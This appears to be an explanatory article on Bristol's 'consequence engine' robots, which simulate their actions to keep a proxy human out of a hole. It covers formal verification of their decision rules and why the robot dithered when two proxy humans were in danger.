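# Robots that simulate the consequences of their actions to keep people from harm: experiments, proofs and transparency

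## What a consequence engine is and how a program's choices can be proved correct

A consequence engine is the part of a robot that simulates each action the robot could take next to predict its effects on the robot and people nearby. The robot's control program can then rule out harmful actions before the robot moves. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built such an engine in 2014 and tested it on small wheeled robots. One robot, called the ethical robot, carried the engine and had to keep another from driving into a hole. The robot in danger, called the proxy human, had no engine and stood in for a person. Computer scientists at the University of Liverpool then worked on how to prove that such a program picks the action it should in every situation, including those nobody had thought to test.

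### Simulating before acting

The design comes from Alan Winfield, the roboticist who led the Bristol work. *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) begins with the internal model, a simulation that the robot holds of itself, its surroundings and the other agents in them. A robot with such a model can work out what would happen if it carried out a given action, and which of several possible next actions it should choose. A simulator is enough to predict what would happen, but to choose an action the robot must also rank the outcomes, and any ethics enters through that ranking.

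The engine works in a loop. A tracking system supplies the position, speed and direction of everything around the robot. The simulator starts from that layout, runs one candidate action for a fixed period of simulated time, and records where everyone ended up and whether anything collided. Then it resets to the same layout and runs the next candidate. The simulated robot runs the same control program as the real one, so it should react as the real one would. The controller receives the results only after the simulator has run the last candidate.

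Winfield gives an example with no people in it. A robot has a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead, and the engine simulates its four possible actions. If the robot goes ahead left, it hits the wall after 5 cm. If it goes straight ahead, it falls into the hole after 10 cm. If it goes ahead right, it travels 20 cm safely, and if it stands still, it stays safe. The engine passes the two safe actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which does the navigating and picks ahead right because that brings the robot nearer its destination.

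Control engineers had long used "internal model" in a narrower sense. Their model is typically a set of differential equations for the machine under control, and the surroundings enter only as disturbances. A cruise control built that way contains equations for the car, treats a hill as a disturbance, and does not represent pedestrians. Winfield's simulation has to include the hole and the person because it is meant to predict harm to the person.

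Winfield takes the idea behind the consequence engine from the computer scientist John Holland, who wrote in 1992 that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of its actions "without actually committing itself to those actions". He also borrows a classification of creatures from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures learn by trying actions out, which works well unless a trial kills them. Popperian creatures discard bad actions before trying them. Winfield places the Bristol robot in this last class in his Robohub article *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014).

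Other groups had already built robots that simulated themselves. In 2006 Josh Bongard and colleagues described a four-legged, starfish-like robot that used an internal simulation to learn the shape of its own body, and to learn its new shape and recover after damage. It modelled only itself. In the same year Vaughan and Zuluaga, in *Use Your Illusion*, reported a mobile robot that rehearsed tasks in a simulation of itself and its environment before attempting them. They thought this most useful where a mistake could destroy the robot, and tested it in simulation and in the real world. Because the simulation included the environment, Winfield regards this work as perhaps the first experimental demonstration of a robot using a model of itself to foresee and avoid unsafe actions. In both projects the danger was to the robot. The Bristol group added a second agent to the simulation, and their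 robot took into account what would happen to that agent when choosing its actions.

### Governors, and the harm that comes from doing nothing

A governor is a separate component that checks the actions an ordinary controller proposes and blocks those that break a rule. Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes it as the system usually credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor intercepted any command that involved lethal force, assembled the evidence in logical form and compared it with a list of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoed any command that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unmet.

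Winfield presented the consequence engine as a governor too. It runs alongside the controller and, as he put it on Robohub, "it tells it what not to do". The robot can work normally without the engine, which makes the engine easier to test or verify separately. Winfield also argues that adding the engine cannot make a robot less safe. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is merely overcautious, and if it wrongly allows an unsafe one, the robot would have done the same thing without the engine.

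That argument does not always hold, because the two mistakes can occur together. The engine can block the safe action that the controller preferred and pass an unsafe one, which the controller then takes. Without the engine, the robot would have taken the safe action. The argument also stops applying to the robot's own safety once a rule about protecting people can override that safety, because the robot will then take risks on purpose.

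A bigger problem with vetoes is that a component that can only delete actions cannot add one that would help. Suppose a person is walking towards a hole while a robot runs an errand, and the robot's controller proposes two actions, carrying on and stopping. Neither would touch the person, so a rule against injuring people permits both, and the person falls. A stricter rule that also forbade failing to help would remove both actions and leave the robot with none. Stepping into the person's path would help, but the controller did not propose it.

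Dennis and Fisher call the missing ability proactivity, and the Bristol researchers supplied it in two ways. In 2014 they had the robot's controller propose moves to many points on a grid, so that the options already included intercepting moves and the engine could steer the choice towards them. In 2019 Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, instead used an ethical layer, a separate part of the control software that checks, blocks or replaces the controller's proposals. If every proposal would leave the person in danger, the layer generates interceptions of its own. Bremner and colleagues objected to the earlier method because it works only when there are few enough possible moves to simulate, and because it requires changes to the core controller, which loses much of the benefit of having a separate component to test.

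The duty to act appears in the best-known rules for robots, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. In paraphrase, his three laws are:

1. A robot may not hurt a human being, nor let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except an order that would break the first law.
3. A robot must protect itself, so long as this breaks neither of the other two laws.

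The researchers who programmed Asimov's laws into robots did not endorse them as a moral theory. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) remark that nobody has seriously proposed building real robots to Asimov's specification, and they say they are not suggesting that an ethicist would accept their robot as ethical. Bremner and colleagues needed a code to judge a robot's behaviour against, but found no agreement on which code a robot should follow, even in simple scenarios. Asimov's was familiar, simple and already about robots, whereas a general moral theory would have needed adapting. Its laws are also strictly ordered, which suits a program because it can compare two actions by the danger to the human and go on to the next consideration only if they tie. A well-known gap in the laws is that they do not settle whom to save when two people are in danger and the robot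 can reach only one.

Winfield had written in an introductory book on robotics that robots cannot be ethical. By the time of Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he had changed his mind, at least about "minimally ethical" robots. He credited the change to Michael Fisher, a long-term collaborator who had kept arguing with him about it. Fisher works on formal verification, which uses logic to establish that a system meets a specification.

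### Checking every run

Winfield distinguishes verification, which is checking that a design is correct, from validation, which is checking that the robot is safe in use. Experiments with robots mostly serve validation, and each trial is evidence about the conditions in which it was run. The Liverpool group used model checking for verification. In model checking, a program explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them.

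A toy example is enough to see how it works. A person is far from a hole, near it or in it, and at each tick of a clock the person either stays put or moves one step closer. A robot is either idle or blocking the edge. Its rule is to move into the blocking position when it sees that the person is near, and the move takes one tick. Once the robot is blocking, the person cannot get past. This gives four reachable states:

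| Person | Robot | What can happen in the next tick |
|---|---|---|
| far | idle | the person stays, or steps to "near" |
| near | idle | the robot moves to block; meanwhile the person stays, or steps into the hole |
| near | blocking | nothing changes |
| in the hole | blocking | nothing changes |

The property to check is that the person is never in the hole. Suppose people who come near the hole hesitate for a tick nine times out of ten. A tester who runs ten trials has about a 35% chance of seeing no falls, and might well conclude that the rule works.

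A model checker follows every possible next step from each state instead of sampling runs, and it stops when every step leads to a state it has already visited. Here it finds the path from far to near to the hole and returns it as a counterexample. If the rule is changed so that the robot moves to block as soon as it sees anyone, near or far, the checker finds three reachable states (far and idle, far and blocking, near and blocking), and the person is not in the hole in any of them. This proves that the person never falls in the model, however long the run, even though there are infinitely many runs because the person can dawdle for as long as they like. A real person who covered two steps in one tick would still fall, but the proof would remain valid because it is only about the model.

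Temporal logic provides a notation for properties like these, which involve time. In a given run, □p ("always p") means that p holds now and at every later moment, and ◇p ("eventually p") means that p holds now or at some later moment. The checker reports a property as true only if every run satisfies it. In the example, □¬(person in hole) and ◇(robot blocking) both fail under the original rule and hold under the new one. The second fails under the original rule because the robot stays idle for ever in a run where the person stays far away for ever.

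The toy model is written by hand and can misrepresent the program that actually runs. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore distinguish checking a model of a system from checking the program itself. Checking the program itself is feasible for programs written in Java, because a modified version of the software that executes them can steer a program down each of its possible paths in turn. Their tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), does this. A physical arena has no finite list of states, so checking the robot together with its surroundings still requires replacing those surroundings with something much simpler.

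AJPF is built for one kind of program, the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Explicit rules connect them, each with a condition and a body. One rule might be "if I believe that the person is near the hole and that my path to the person is clear, go to the person." The agent takes in new perceptions as beliefs, selects a rule whose condition is true, carries out the body and starts again. These programs suit a model checker because a small number of yes-or-no beliefs keeps the number of states manageable. Bremner and colleagues point out that arbitrary numerical scores tend to make the search enormous or infinite. People can also read the rules and trace which one led to a given action.

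The properties that AJPF checks can refer to the agent's beliefs. B(r, p) means that robot r believes p, so a property might read □(B(r, danger) → ¬B(r, selected(carry_on))), which means that whenever the robot believes the person is in danger, it does not believe that carrying on is the selected action. To check the decision-making program alone, the researchers use the model checker to feed it every combination of incoming information, true or false, and examine how it responds. Bremner and colleagues liken this to exhaustive testing. They acknowledge that in an unpredictable world nobody can prove that an agent will always do the right thing, but say one can prove that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". For example, if the tracking system loses sight of the person, the property above can still hold while the person falls into the hole.

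Fisher and Louise Dennis, his colleague at Liverpool, already had most of these tools. Their group had been developing its verification framework for eight years when it took on Winfield's robot, according to University of Liverpool (2014). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported the collaboration through a project called Verifiable Autonomy. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Robot Ethics* lists Liverpool as the lead and Sheffield as the third partner, with Bristol responsible for building robots that can behave ethically. The project held its first full meeting in Sheffield in December 2014 (Verifiable Autonomy, 2014). By then Bristol had a working robot. Christian Blum, a doctoral student from the Humboldt University of Berlin, had joined Winfield's group from January to June that year and had got the first consequence engine working with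 the Bristol researcher Wenguo Liu.

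## The 2014 experiment: one robot, one person and a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu presented their first results at a robotics conference in September 2014. They start from a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole deep enough to injure either of them. The robot can turn left, go straight ahead, turn right or stand still. If only its own safety counts, turning left and standing still are both good options, because the hole lies straight ahead and a right turn would probably end in a collision with the person. If the robot can also simulate the person, it has a reason to turn right, because the collision would keep her out of the hole.

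The idea came from everyday life. Someone who sees a stranger about to walk into a hole in the pavement will most likely intervene. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) points out that this requires both good will and the ability to predict what the stranger's next few steps will lead to.

### One cycle of the engine

The design divides the work among five pieces of software, which run in this order:

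1. The tracker locates both robots.
2. The consequence engine simulates every candidate action from those positions.
3. The action evaluator turns each simulated outcome into two numbers, one for the danger to the robot and one for the danger to the human.
4. The safety/ethical logic applies a rule to those numbers and gives each action a weight.
5. The action selection mechanism, which belongs to the robot's ordinary controller, uses the weights to pick an action, and the robot carries it out.

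Because the engine runs separately from the controller's main loop, the controller can run ten times a second while the engine completes only two cycles. The robot therefore follows its last selected action for about five control steps before new weights arrive. If the engine ran inside the loop, every motor command would have to wait for a full set of simulations. With the two separated, though, if a danger appears just after a cycle begins, the engine doesn't account for it until the next cycle, so almost a second can pass before it affects what the robot does.

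Winfield and colleagues separate the evaluator, which deals with physical consequences, from the safety/ethical logic, which determines how the robot responds to them. The separation is not quite complete, because whoever scores a collision 4 and a fall 10 has already judged the fall to be worse, and the robot's choice depends on that judgement.

### Why the robot chooses the collision

The scores run from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A low-speed collision gets 4, as something unsafe but probably not serious. For the thought experiment, Winfield and colleagues give these values:

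| Candidate action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the logic outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it outputs the action or actions that are least unsafe for the person.

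Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the second branch applies, and "ahead right" has the lowest score. The robot rejects two actions that would have been safe for itself and takes the only one in which it hits the person, because in every other case she falls.

If the robot is too far away to reach her in time, "ahead right" also scores 10 for the person, so all four of her scores are the same. She then counts as "equally safe" under the first branch, even though she falls whatever the robot does, and the robot turns left or stands still. Under this rule, the robot puts itself at risk only when its choice changes what happens to her.

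Winfield and colleagues say the rule matches Asimov's first law well. In this scenario the robot cannot obey both halves of that law, because it must either hit the person or let her fall. It chooses the collision, which scores 4 for danger, over the fall, which scores 10. Winfield (2014) also claims a match with the third law, on self-protection, in a blog post about the experiment, *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*.

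The rule matches the third law less closely, because the second branch does not use the robot's own score. If the robot's score for "ahead right" were 10 instead of 4, so that the rescue destroyed it, the rule would give the same answer, as Asimov's ordering requires. But suppose the robot had two ways of blocking the person, both scoring 4 for her, and only one of them destroyed the robot. The rule would output both, whereas the third law would require the one the robot survives. The size of the benefit to the person does not matter either, so the robot would accept a 10 for itself to lower her score from 1 to 0.

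In his 2025 talk, Winfield instead describes the robot as choosing the action with "the lowest combined outcome values". Adding the two columns gives 10, 20, 8 and 10, so this rule also selects "ahead right". With other scores, the two rules can disagree. If the collision scored 7 for the robot, the total for "ahead right" would be 11, and a robot that minimised the total would let the person fall, while one following the printed rule would still block her. The printed rule also fits the question in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, the team's slides for a Vienna workshop (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015), of which action would do the least harm to the human.

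### From four actions to thirty

Nobody could prepare a table like this by hand for a moving robot, because the useful actions change from moment to moment. For the real robot, Winfield and colleagues laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a 1 m by 1 m area around the hole and the robot's goal. Each candidate action was to drive to one of these 30 points. The engine also simulated the points that lay inside the hole. A grid of the same density over the whole arena would have needed about 120 points, more than the computer could simulate in time.

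The team scored the points with potential functions, which assign a number to every point on the floor, and the robot headed for the point with the best number. The ethical robot had two of these functions. One drew it towards its goal and depended on the remaining distance. The other was stronger and favoured points that would take it towards the proxy human, but it was zero unless the simulation showed the proxy human in imminent danger. The safety/ethical logic then adjusted the sum of the two for the dangers that the simulation had predicted.

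Winfield and colleagues describe all this in words. In symbols, with higher values being better, the value of a grid point *p* comes to

V(*p*) = G(*p*) + R(*p*) − D(*p*)

where G is the pull of the goal, R is the pull of a robot in danger, and D is a penalty for an action that ends badly in simulation. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh any attraction. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, used the same kind of engine to steer one robot through a corridor full of others, and they give a typical penalty as 100 times the largest value that any action has before penalties.

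R has no counterpart in the four-action table, where the robot approaches the person only because the simulation predicts a better outcome for her if it does. R is closer to a ready-made instruction to go towards anyone in danger. Winfield and colleagues say R is not strictly necessary but makes the robot react significantly faster. They report no runs without it, so the trials do not show how well the robot would have done by comparing simulated outcomes alone.

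A writer for the electronics magazine Elektor objected to Winfield that the robot in the experiment faced one situation with a limited set of responses, whereas the human world contains endless situations and nobody can program a response to each. In Elektor's *Ethical robots and robot ethics*, Winfield replies that his team programmed only how the robot chooses between alternatives, not all those situations, and that the simulation handles the rest.

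That is a fair description of the design, but the team also programmed in the layout of the arena, the set of target points and the pull towards a robot in danger. They acknowledge that the robot could not respond to changes in its environment, because they had written the simulated world in advance. If someone had moved the hole without updating the simulation, the robot would have steered around the hole's old position. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, likewise finds the robots' behaviour "quite specific to one situation", though she counts it a strength that the team built and tested something practical.

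### The simulation budget

The simulator's speed determined how many actions the robot could simulate in each cycle. The team used Stage, an open-source robot simulator, which ran at about 600 times real time on their computer. A new cycle began every 0.5 s, so each cycle had room for 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds of simulated time. Each candidate action needed 10 seconds of look-ahead, so the robot could simulate 300 ÷ 10 = 30 actions per cycle. The team left scoring the actions and choosing one out of this calculation because both took negligible time.

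The further ahead the engine looked, the fewer actions it could test. With 20 seconds of look-ahead, it could have tested only 15. With 5 seconds it could have tested 60, but it would have had half as much warning. In the 10 seconds that the engine simulated, the proxy human travelled 70 cm, so the engine could not predict a fall until the proxy human was within about 70 cm of the hole. The ethical robot could travel at most 1 m in that time, so it could rescue someone only if it could reach their path within that distance.

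Each simulation also assumed that the robot would stick to one action for the full 10 seconds, although the real robot could switch every half-second. Including switches soon makes the simulation too slow. With just one switch, halfway through, the robot would have to test 30 × 30 = 900 sequences, which would take 15 seconds instead of half a second. Blum and colleagues list this growth in the number of sequences among the unsolved problems.

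The 2014 paper by Winfield and colleagues wrongly gives a top speed of 1.0 m/s, at which a robot would cover 10 m in 10 seconds, more than four times the length of the arena. The paper's look-ahead distances imply 0.1 m/s for the ethical robot and 0.07 m/s for the proxy human. Winfield's lecture slides, *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (2015), also give the second speed, equating 10 seconds with 0.7 m. Blum and colleagues put the top speed of the same model of robot at about 0.1 m/s, although they too print 1 m/s in their list of the robot's commands. In their measurements, a robot that drove at full speed, swerving only to avoid obstacles, covered 1.93 m in 19.6 seconds on average, just under 0.1 m/s. The 1.0 was probably a setting that meant full speed, with the unit added by mistake, which would fit the proxy human's setting of 0.7.

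The factor of ten matters for judging whether two cycles a second are enough. At 0.1 m/s the ethical robot moves 5 cm between cycles, so each new set of simulations starts from almost the same layout as the last. At 1.0 m/s it would move 50 cm, nearly the width of the hole. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s moves 70 cm in that time, twenty times as far as the proxy human did. An engine that worked well in this arena would need to run much faster or simulate much further ahead to keep up with a pedestrian.

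### The arena and the two trials

The robots were e-pucks, small wheeled machines designed for teaching. The arena measured 220 cm by 180 cm and still had markings from its use as a robot football pitch. The hole was virtual, a 60 cm by 60 cm square defined by coordinates. Only the ethical robot received those coordinates, so the proxy human had no way to avoid the hole.

A commercial motion-capture system tracked reflective balls on top of each robot and sent their positions over a wireless network, so the ethical robot did not use its own sensors to find out where things were. The simulator, Stage, ran on a laptop because it needed more computing power than the e-puck's add-on board had. The team put the rest of the engine and the action selection on the laptop too, to reduce network delays and make it easier to log data. The robot itself ran the routines for driving to a point, going straight,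 stopping and avoiding obstacles at close range. On Robohub, Winfield defended the arrangement by saying the simulator was "logically" inside the robot. That is reasonable for a test of the decision-making, but the trials do not show that a robot could carry all this equipment itself.

In Trial 1, the ethical robot was alone in the arena. The team chose its start and goal so that it would have driven into the hole if it had simply headed for the goal. The engine penalised actions that ended in the hole, and the robot went round it and reached its goal in every run. This showed that the engine could keep the robot itself safe, and it gave the team a normal path to compare with what the robot did when someone else was in danger.

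Trial 2 kept the same start and goal and added the proxy human, which began near the lower edge of the arena, pointing at the hole. Its program was to go straight ahead and avoid obstacles. Winfield and colleagues give the timing of a typical run:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.4 s | both robots are under way, the ethical robot towards its goal and the proxy human towards the hole |
| 4.0 s | the engine predicts that the proxy human will fall, and the ethical robot leaves its path |
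| 5.6 s | the ethical robot intercepts the proxy human |
| 9.4 s | the proxy human is out of danger, and the ethical robot resumes its journey |
| 14.8 s | the ethical robot reaches its goal |

The interception came 1.6 seconds after the prediction, and the ethical robot can have moved at most about 16 cm in that time. The two robots were evidently close together by then, and the rescue needed only a short detour.

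The ethical robot diverted the proxy human in every run. Its path began and ended as in trial 1 but had a detour in the middle, which is good evidence that the engine's predictions caused the change. The team report no runs with the proxy human present and the engine switched off. This is a small gap, since a robot that drives straight at a hole it cannot detect will almost certainly reach it.

The success rate of 100% is harder to interpret, because Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs in either trial, though they report 33 runs for a third trial with two proxy humans in danger at once. If there were ten runs, for example, ten successes would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a robot that fails about one time in four. The runs also differed only slightly in where and when the robots started. The two trials show that the whole system, from tracker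 to wheels, can work in real time, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail in other layouts.

### What turned the proxy human aside

The ethical robot diverted the proxy human from the hole by driving into its path, which triggered the proxy human's own obstacle avoidance. This used a scheme from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which sensor readings act directly on the wheels, so that a robot turns away from an obstacle on either side. The infrared sensors had a range of only a few centimetres, so the ethical robot had to come very close. After turning, the proxy human continued on its new heading, which took it past the hole.

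The collision in the outcome table was therefore a near miss in the arena. Winfield explains in his 2025 talk that the score of 4 stands for a collision, but that what happened was "simple obstacle avoidance". The experiment tested whether the robot would choose an action that its designers had labelled a collision, not what happens when a robot runs into someone.

The rescue also depended on how the proxy human was programmed. It always detected obstacles at close range and turned away from them, and it had no destination, so it never turned back. Real people are usually going somewhere, so they may step round a robot in their way and carry on towards the hole, or they may not notice it, trip over it and fall in. Blum and colleagues say that human behaviour is vastly more complex than that of the proxy humans in their corridor, which can at best stand for people absorbed in their phones.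 Such people are also the least likely to react to a small robot at their feet.

A robot large enough to stop a person by force would cause a real collision, so the collision's score would have to be an estimate of injury. The robot's choice would depend on that estimate. If the impact would knock a frail person to the ground, the collision might be scored 10, the same as falling into the hole. All four of the person's scores would then be equal, so the first branch of the rule would apply, and the robot would turn left or stand still while she walked into the hole.

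## Two people in danger: why the robot dithered

While writing up their first two trials, Winfield and colleagues decided that the paper needed more than a working robot. For trial 3 they put a second proxy human, H2, in the arena with the first, H. Both started facing the hole, at the same distance from it. The ethical robot had the same starting position, goal and program as in trial 2. The team chose the starting positions so that the engine would predict both falls at about the same time, and they added no rule about whom to save.

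### Thirty-three runs

Winfield and colleagues report that the ethical robot rescued at least one proxy human in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. Winfield's blog gives matching counts of 16 runs with one rescue, 3 with two and 14 with none. In *The Thinking Robot*, a recorded lecture, Winfield mentions only two double rescues, but two would be 6% of the runs, so three is the better figure.

The robot saved 22 of the 66 proxy humans in danger, or one in three. Winfield says in the lecture that it could have saved one in every run. If so, a robot that picked one proxy human in each run and stayed with that choice would have saved at least 33.

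The videos showed what had gone wrong. The robot started towards one proxy human, turned towards the other, and sometimes turned back again, until it was too late for both. Winfield calls this dithering. The paper gives the timing of one such run:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.7 s | the engine predicts that both proxy humans will fall |
| 7.6 s | the ethical robot has still not settled on either |
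| 10.5 s | it misses its chance to rescue either one |
| 14.8 s | it turns back towards its goal |
| 21.2 s | it reaches its goal |

4.8 seconds passed between the prediction and the missed chance. In that time the engine completed nine or ten cycles, and the robot could have driven 48 cm in a straight line.

### How the time ran out

The engine gave the two rescues about the same score and rescored them every half-second. It kept no record of its previous choice, so the robot could set off towards one person and then switch to the other.

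A made-up example shows how quickly this uses up the time. The robot drives at 10 cm per second and the proxy humans at 7, as in the arena. Suppose each proxy human is 56 cm from the hole and will reach it in 8 seconds. Before then, the robot must reach a point 40 cm to its left to save H, or one 40 cm to its right to save H2.

A robot that goes straight to H arrives after 4 seconds, with 4 seconds to spare. If it instead changes target at every cycle, it moves 5 cm left, then 5 cm right, returning to its starting point every second. At 4 seconds it is in the middle and can still just reach either point. After one more second of alternating it can reach neither, and at 8 seconds both proxy humans fall.

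Changing target less often does not necessarily help, because each change then undoes more driving. If the robot holds each heading for 1.5 seconds, its third change comes at 4.5 seconds. It is then 15 cm to the left of the middle and 55 cm from its new target, with 3.5 seconds left for a drive that takes 5.5. Winfield similarly says in the lecture that after three or four changes it is too late.

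The lack of memory alone does not explain the dithering. After one step towards H, the robot is 35 cm from H's meeting point and 45 cm from the other. The scores partly favoured moving towards anyone in danger, so the step should have made them favour H more. Something else must have shifted the scores back towards the other person.

Several things may have made the robot dither. The blog describes it setting off towards one proxy human and then almost immediately detecting the danger to the other, which would have made the scores also favour moving towards the second. The paper describes the robot as trying to rescue both at once, which suggests that it sometimes headed between them. Prediction errors probably contributed too. The simulation assumed that each proxy human would keep exactly its current heading, but real e-pucks wander. Over the 70 cm that a proxy human covered in a full simulation,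 a heading error of 5 degrees shifts the predicted end point by about 6 cm, slightly more than the robot moved in one cycle. Winfield and colleagues do not publish the scores for each cycle, so it is unclear which of these causes mattered most.

The same lack of memory had been useful in trial 2, when only one person was in danger. Winfield and colleagues say that starting afresh each cycle corrected the simulator's mistakes, because each cycle began from the proxy human's true position and the error shrank as the robot closed in. With two people in danger, starting afresh could also change which one the robot headed for.

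### How noise produced rescues

Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful runs to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted one fall before the other. For at least half a second, only one person then appeared to be in danger.

A very small difference in distance could produce that head start. A proxy human covered 3.5 cm per cycle, so if H was 3.5 cm nearer the hole than H2, the engine would normally predict H's fall a full cycle earlier. If H was only 1 cm nearer, its fall became predictable 0.14 seconds before H2's, and a new cycle would begin in that interval in about 29% of runs.

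Once the robot had turned one proxy human aside, the situation was the same as in trial 2, with one person in danger and no competing target. In the three double rescues, the first rescue was very quick, and slight differences between the two paths left just enough time for the second. A double rescue is impossible in the made-up example because the robot would reach H after 4 seconds and then need 8 more to cross to the other side. Both rescues could fit into 8 seconds only if each meeting point were within about 27 cm of the middle.

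Because the successes depended on noise, the 58% partly reflects how evenly the team had placed the robots. The robot would probably have rescued more if the team had placed them less evenly. The sample is also small, with 14 failures in 33 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from roughly 27% to 59%.

Two robots that both have consequence engines can have a similar problem. *The Thinking Robot* describes simulations in which two of them met head-on and sidestepped in the same direction, as people sometimes do on a pavement. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) reports that real robots passed each other four times out of five, usually because one turned first.

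### What would have stopped it

Several simple changes would have given the robot a stable target. The table shows each one applied to the made-up example, first when both people keep walking and then when the person the robot chose stops safely after 1 second.

| Rule | Both keep walking | The chosen person stops |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at every cycle | someone is saved about one time in ten | the robot saves the other |
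| Toss a coin once and keep to the result | one is saved, each with a 50% chance | the other falls |
| Always save H before H2 | H is saved | the robot saves H2 |
| Keep to whoever the engine flagged first | that person is saved | the other falls |
| Switch only if the other target is clearly better | one is saved | the robot saves the other |

A random choice works only if the robot remembers it. If it chooses at random again every half-second, it wanders around the middle, and its chance of getting 8 steps ahead in one direction within the 16 steps it has is just under 10%. Asimov anticipated this problem in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*. In a passage that a reader of Winfield's blog quoted, a robot facing two exactly equal harms picks one at random and then keeps to it without hesitating.

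A fixed order needs no memory, because it produces the same choice at every cycle. It needs to cover near-ties as well as exact ones, since noise means measured scores are rarely identical. It should also apply only to people the robot can still reach, or the robot will chase H when it can save only H2.

Keeping to the first choice would probably have prevented most or all of the 14 failures, but Winfield and colleagues call it "just as bad" as indecision in their Vienna slides. That is too harsh for this trial, where the proxy humans drove straight on until something got in their way. The objection is stronger outside the arena, where the first person may look up and stop, and a robot that could not change its decision would continue towards someone who was safe. In the lecture, Winfield suggests making decisions "sticky" but giving them a half-life, so that the robot's preference for its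 current target fades with time.

Requiring a margin before switching deals with the same problem more directly. Suppose the robot changes target only when the other meeting point appears at least 5 cm nearer. After one step towards H, it is 10 cm nearer to H's point than to H2's, so only an error of 15 cm or more could make it turn back. This difference then grows by 10 cm with every cycle. If H stops, H is no longer in danger and the robot can go to H2. In the example, it can still arrive in time if H stops within the first 2 seconds. The margin has to be larger than the noise and smaller than the changes that ought to alter the decision, and engineers could find a suitable value by measuring both.

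### Whether the choice needed an ethicist

The team added no such rule because they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma, and because they thought a rule for choosing between H and H2 "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds". In a later editorial in *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues make the general point that engineers need philosophers' advice on the rules for such machines.

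The first reason is good because a tie-break would have hidden a weakness in the design, and the failures harmed nobody. The second is much stronger for some rules than for others. If one person were a child and the other an adult, a rule that ranked them by age would need a moral defence, and an engineer has no special authority to supply it. Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* similarly argues that it is wrong to let designers alone decide how a driverless car reacts. Winfield also says in his lecture that society as a whole should settle the rules for cars, including whether to have any or leave the outcome to chance.

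In trial 3, however, nothing distinguished H from H2, and the robot failed by saving neither. In the standard philosophical example, Buridan's ass starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. The usual lesson is that the ass has good reason to eat and should just pick a pile. The robot likewise had good reason to rescue someone, and it did not need a reason to prefer H in order to keep going towards H.

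There is also more agreement about how to pick fairly than the team's caution suggests. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one stranger or five others may toss a coin, so that everyone has an equal chance. Many philosophers reject that and say the five should come first. But their dispute is about groups of unequal size. When the choice is between one person and another, a coin toss gives both the same chance, and few philosophers in either camp would object to it.

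H and H2 would also both have reason to prefer the toss to what happened. On average, a proxy human in trial 3 had a one-in-three chance of rescue. If the robot could have saved one every time, tossing once and sticking to the result would have raised that chance to at least one in two for each of them. If the robot always saved H first, H2 would survive only when there was time for a second rescue, and could be worse off than with the dithering robot. Someone would have to justify that order, while justifying a remembered coin toss takes little more than the view that one rescue is better than none.

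Leaving the rule out was not neutral either, because the program still determined what happened to the two proxy humans, and in 14 runs both fell. In a laboratory that result is a finding, but a manufacturer that knew of it and sold the robot unchanged would be choosing to accept those failures.

The program also needed a way to combine the dangers to two people, and choosing one is at least as much an ethical decision as choosing how to break a tie. The rule printed in the 2014 paper mentions only one human. It uses scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If the robot can save H, save H2 or stand still, adding the two people's scores gives totals of 14, 14 and 20, and the robot attempts a rescue. If the program uses only the score of the person in greater danger, the result is 10 in every case. The humans then count as "equally safe" whatever the robot does, and it carries on to its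 goal without trying to help anyone.

### Later versions of the dilemma

The Bristol group repeated the two-person case with humanoid robots programmed by Dieter Vanderelst. Winfield (2016), in *Could we make a moral machine?*, captions the video "our indecisive robot can save them both". In *The Thinking Robot* he says the humanoid changes its target just as the e-puck did. Neither source gives a number of runs, so these demonstrations show that the behaviour recurred on different hardware but not how often. Dennis and colleagues also included two humans in the computer grid model they built for their 2015 proof, but this was not another trial with robots.

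Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong* reports that the humanoid usually saves neither person, but it gives no count. In the 2014 trial, the robot saved neither in 42% of runs. The article also mentions that a colleague of Winfield's was working on a robot that could call out or raise an arm. The person would then stop, or answer that they knew what they were doing. This could help a good deal when two people are in danger, because a robot can shout to both at once.

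### The dilemma in the press

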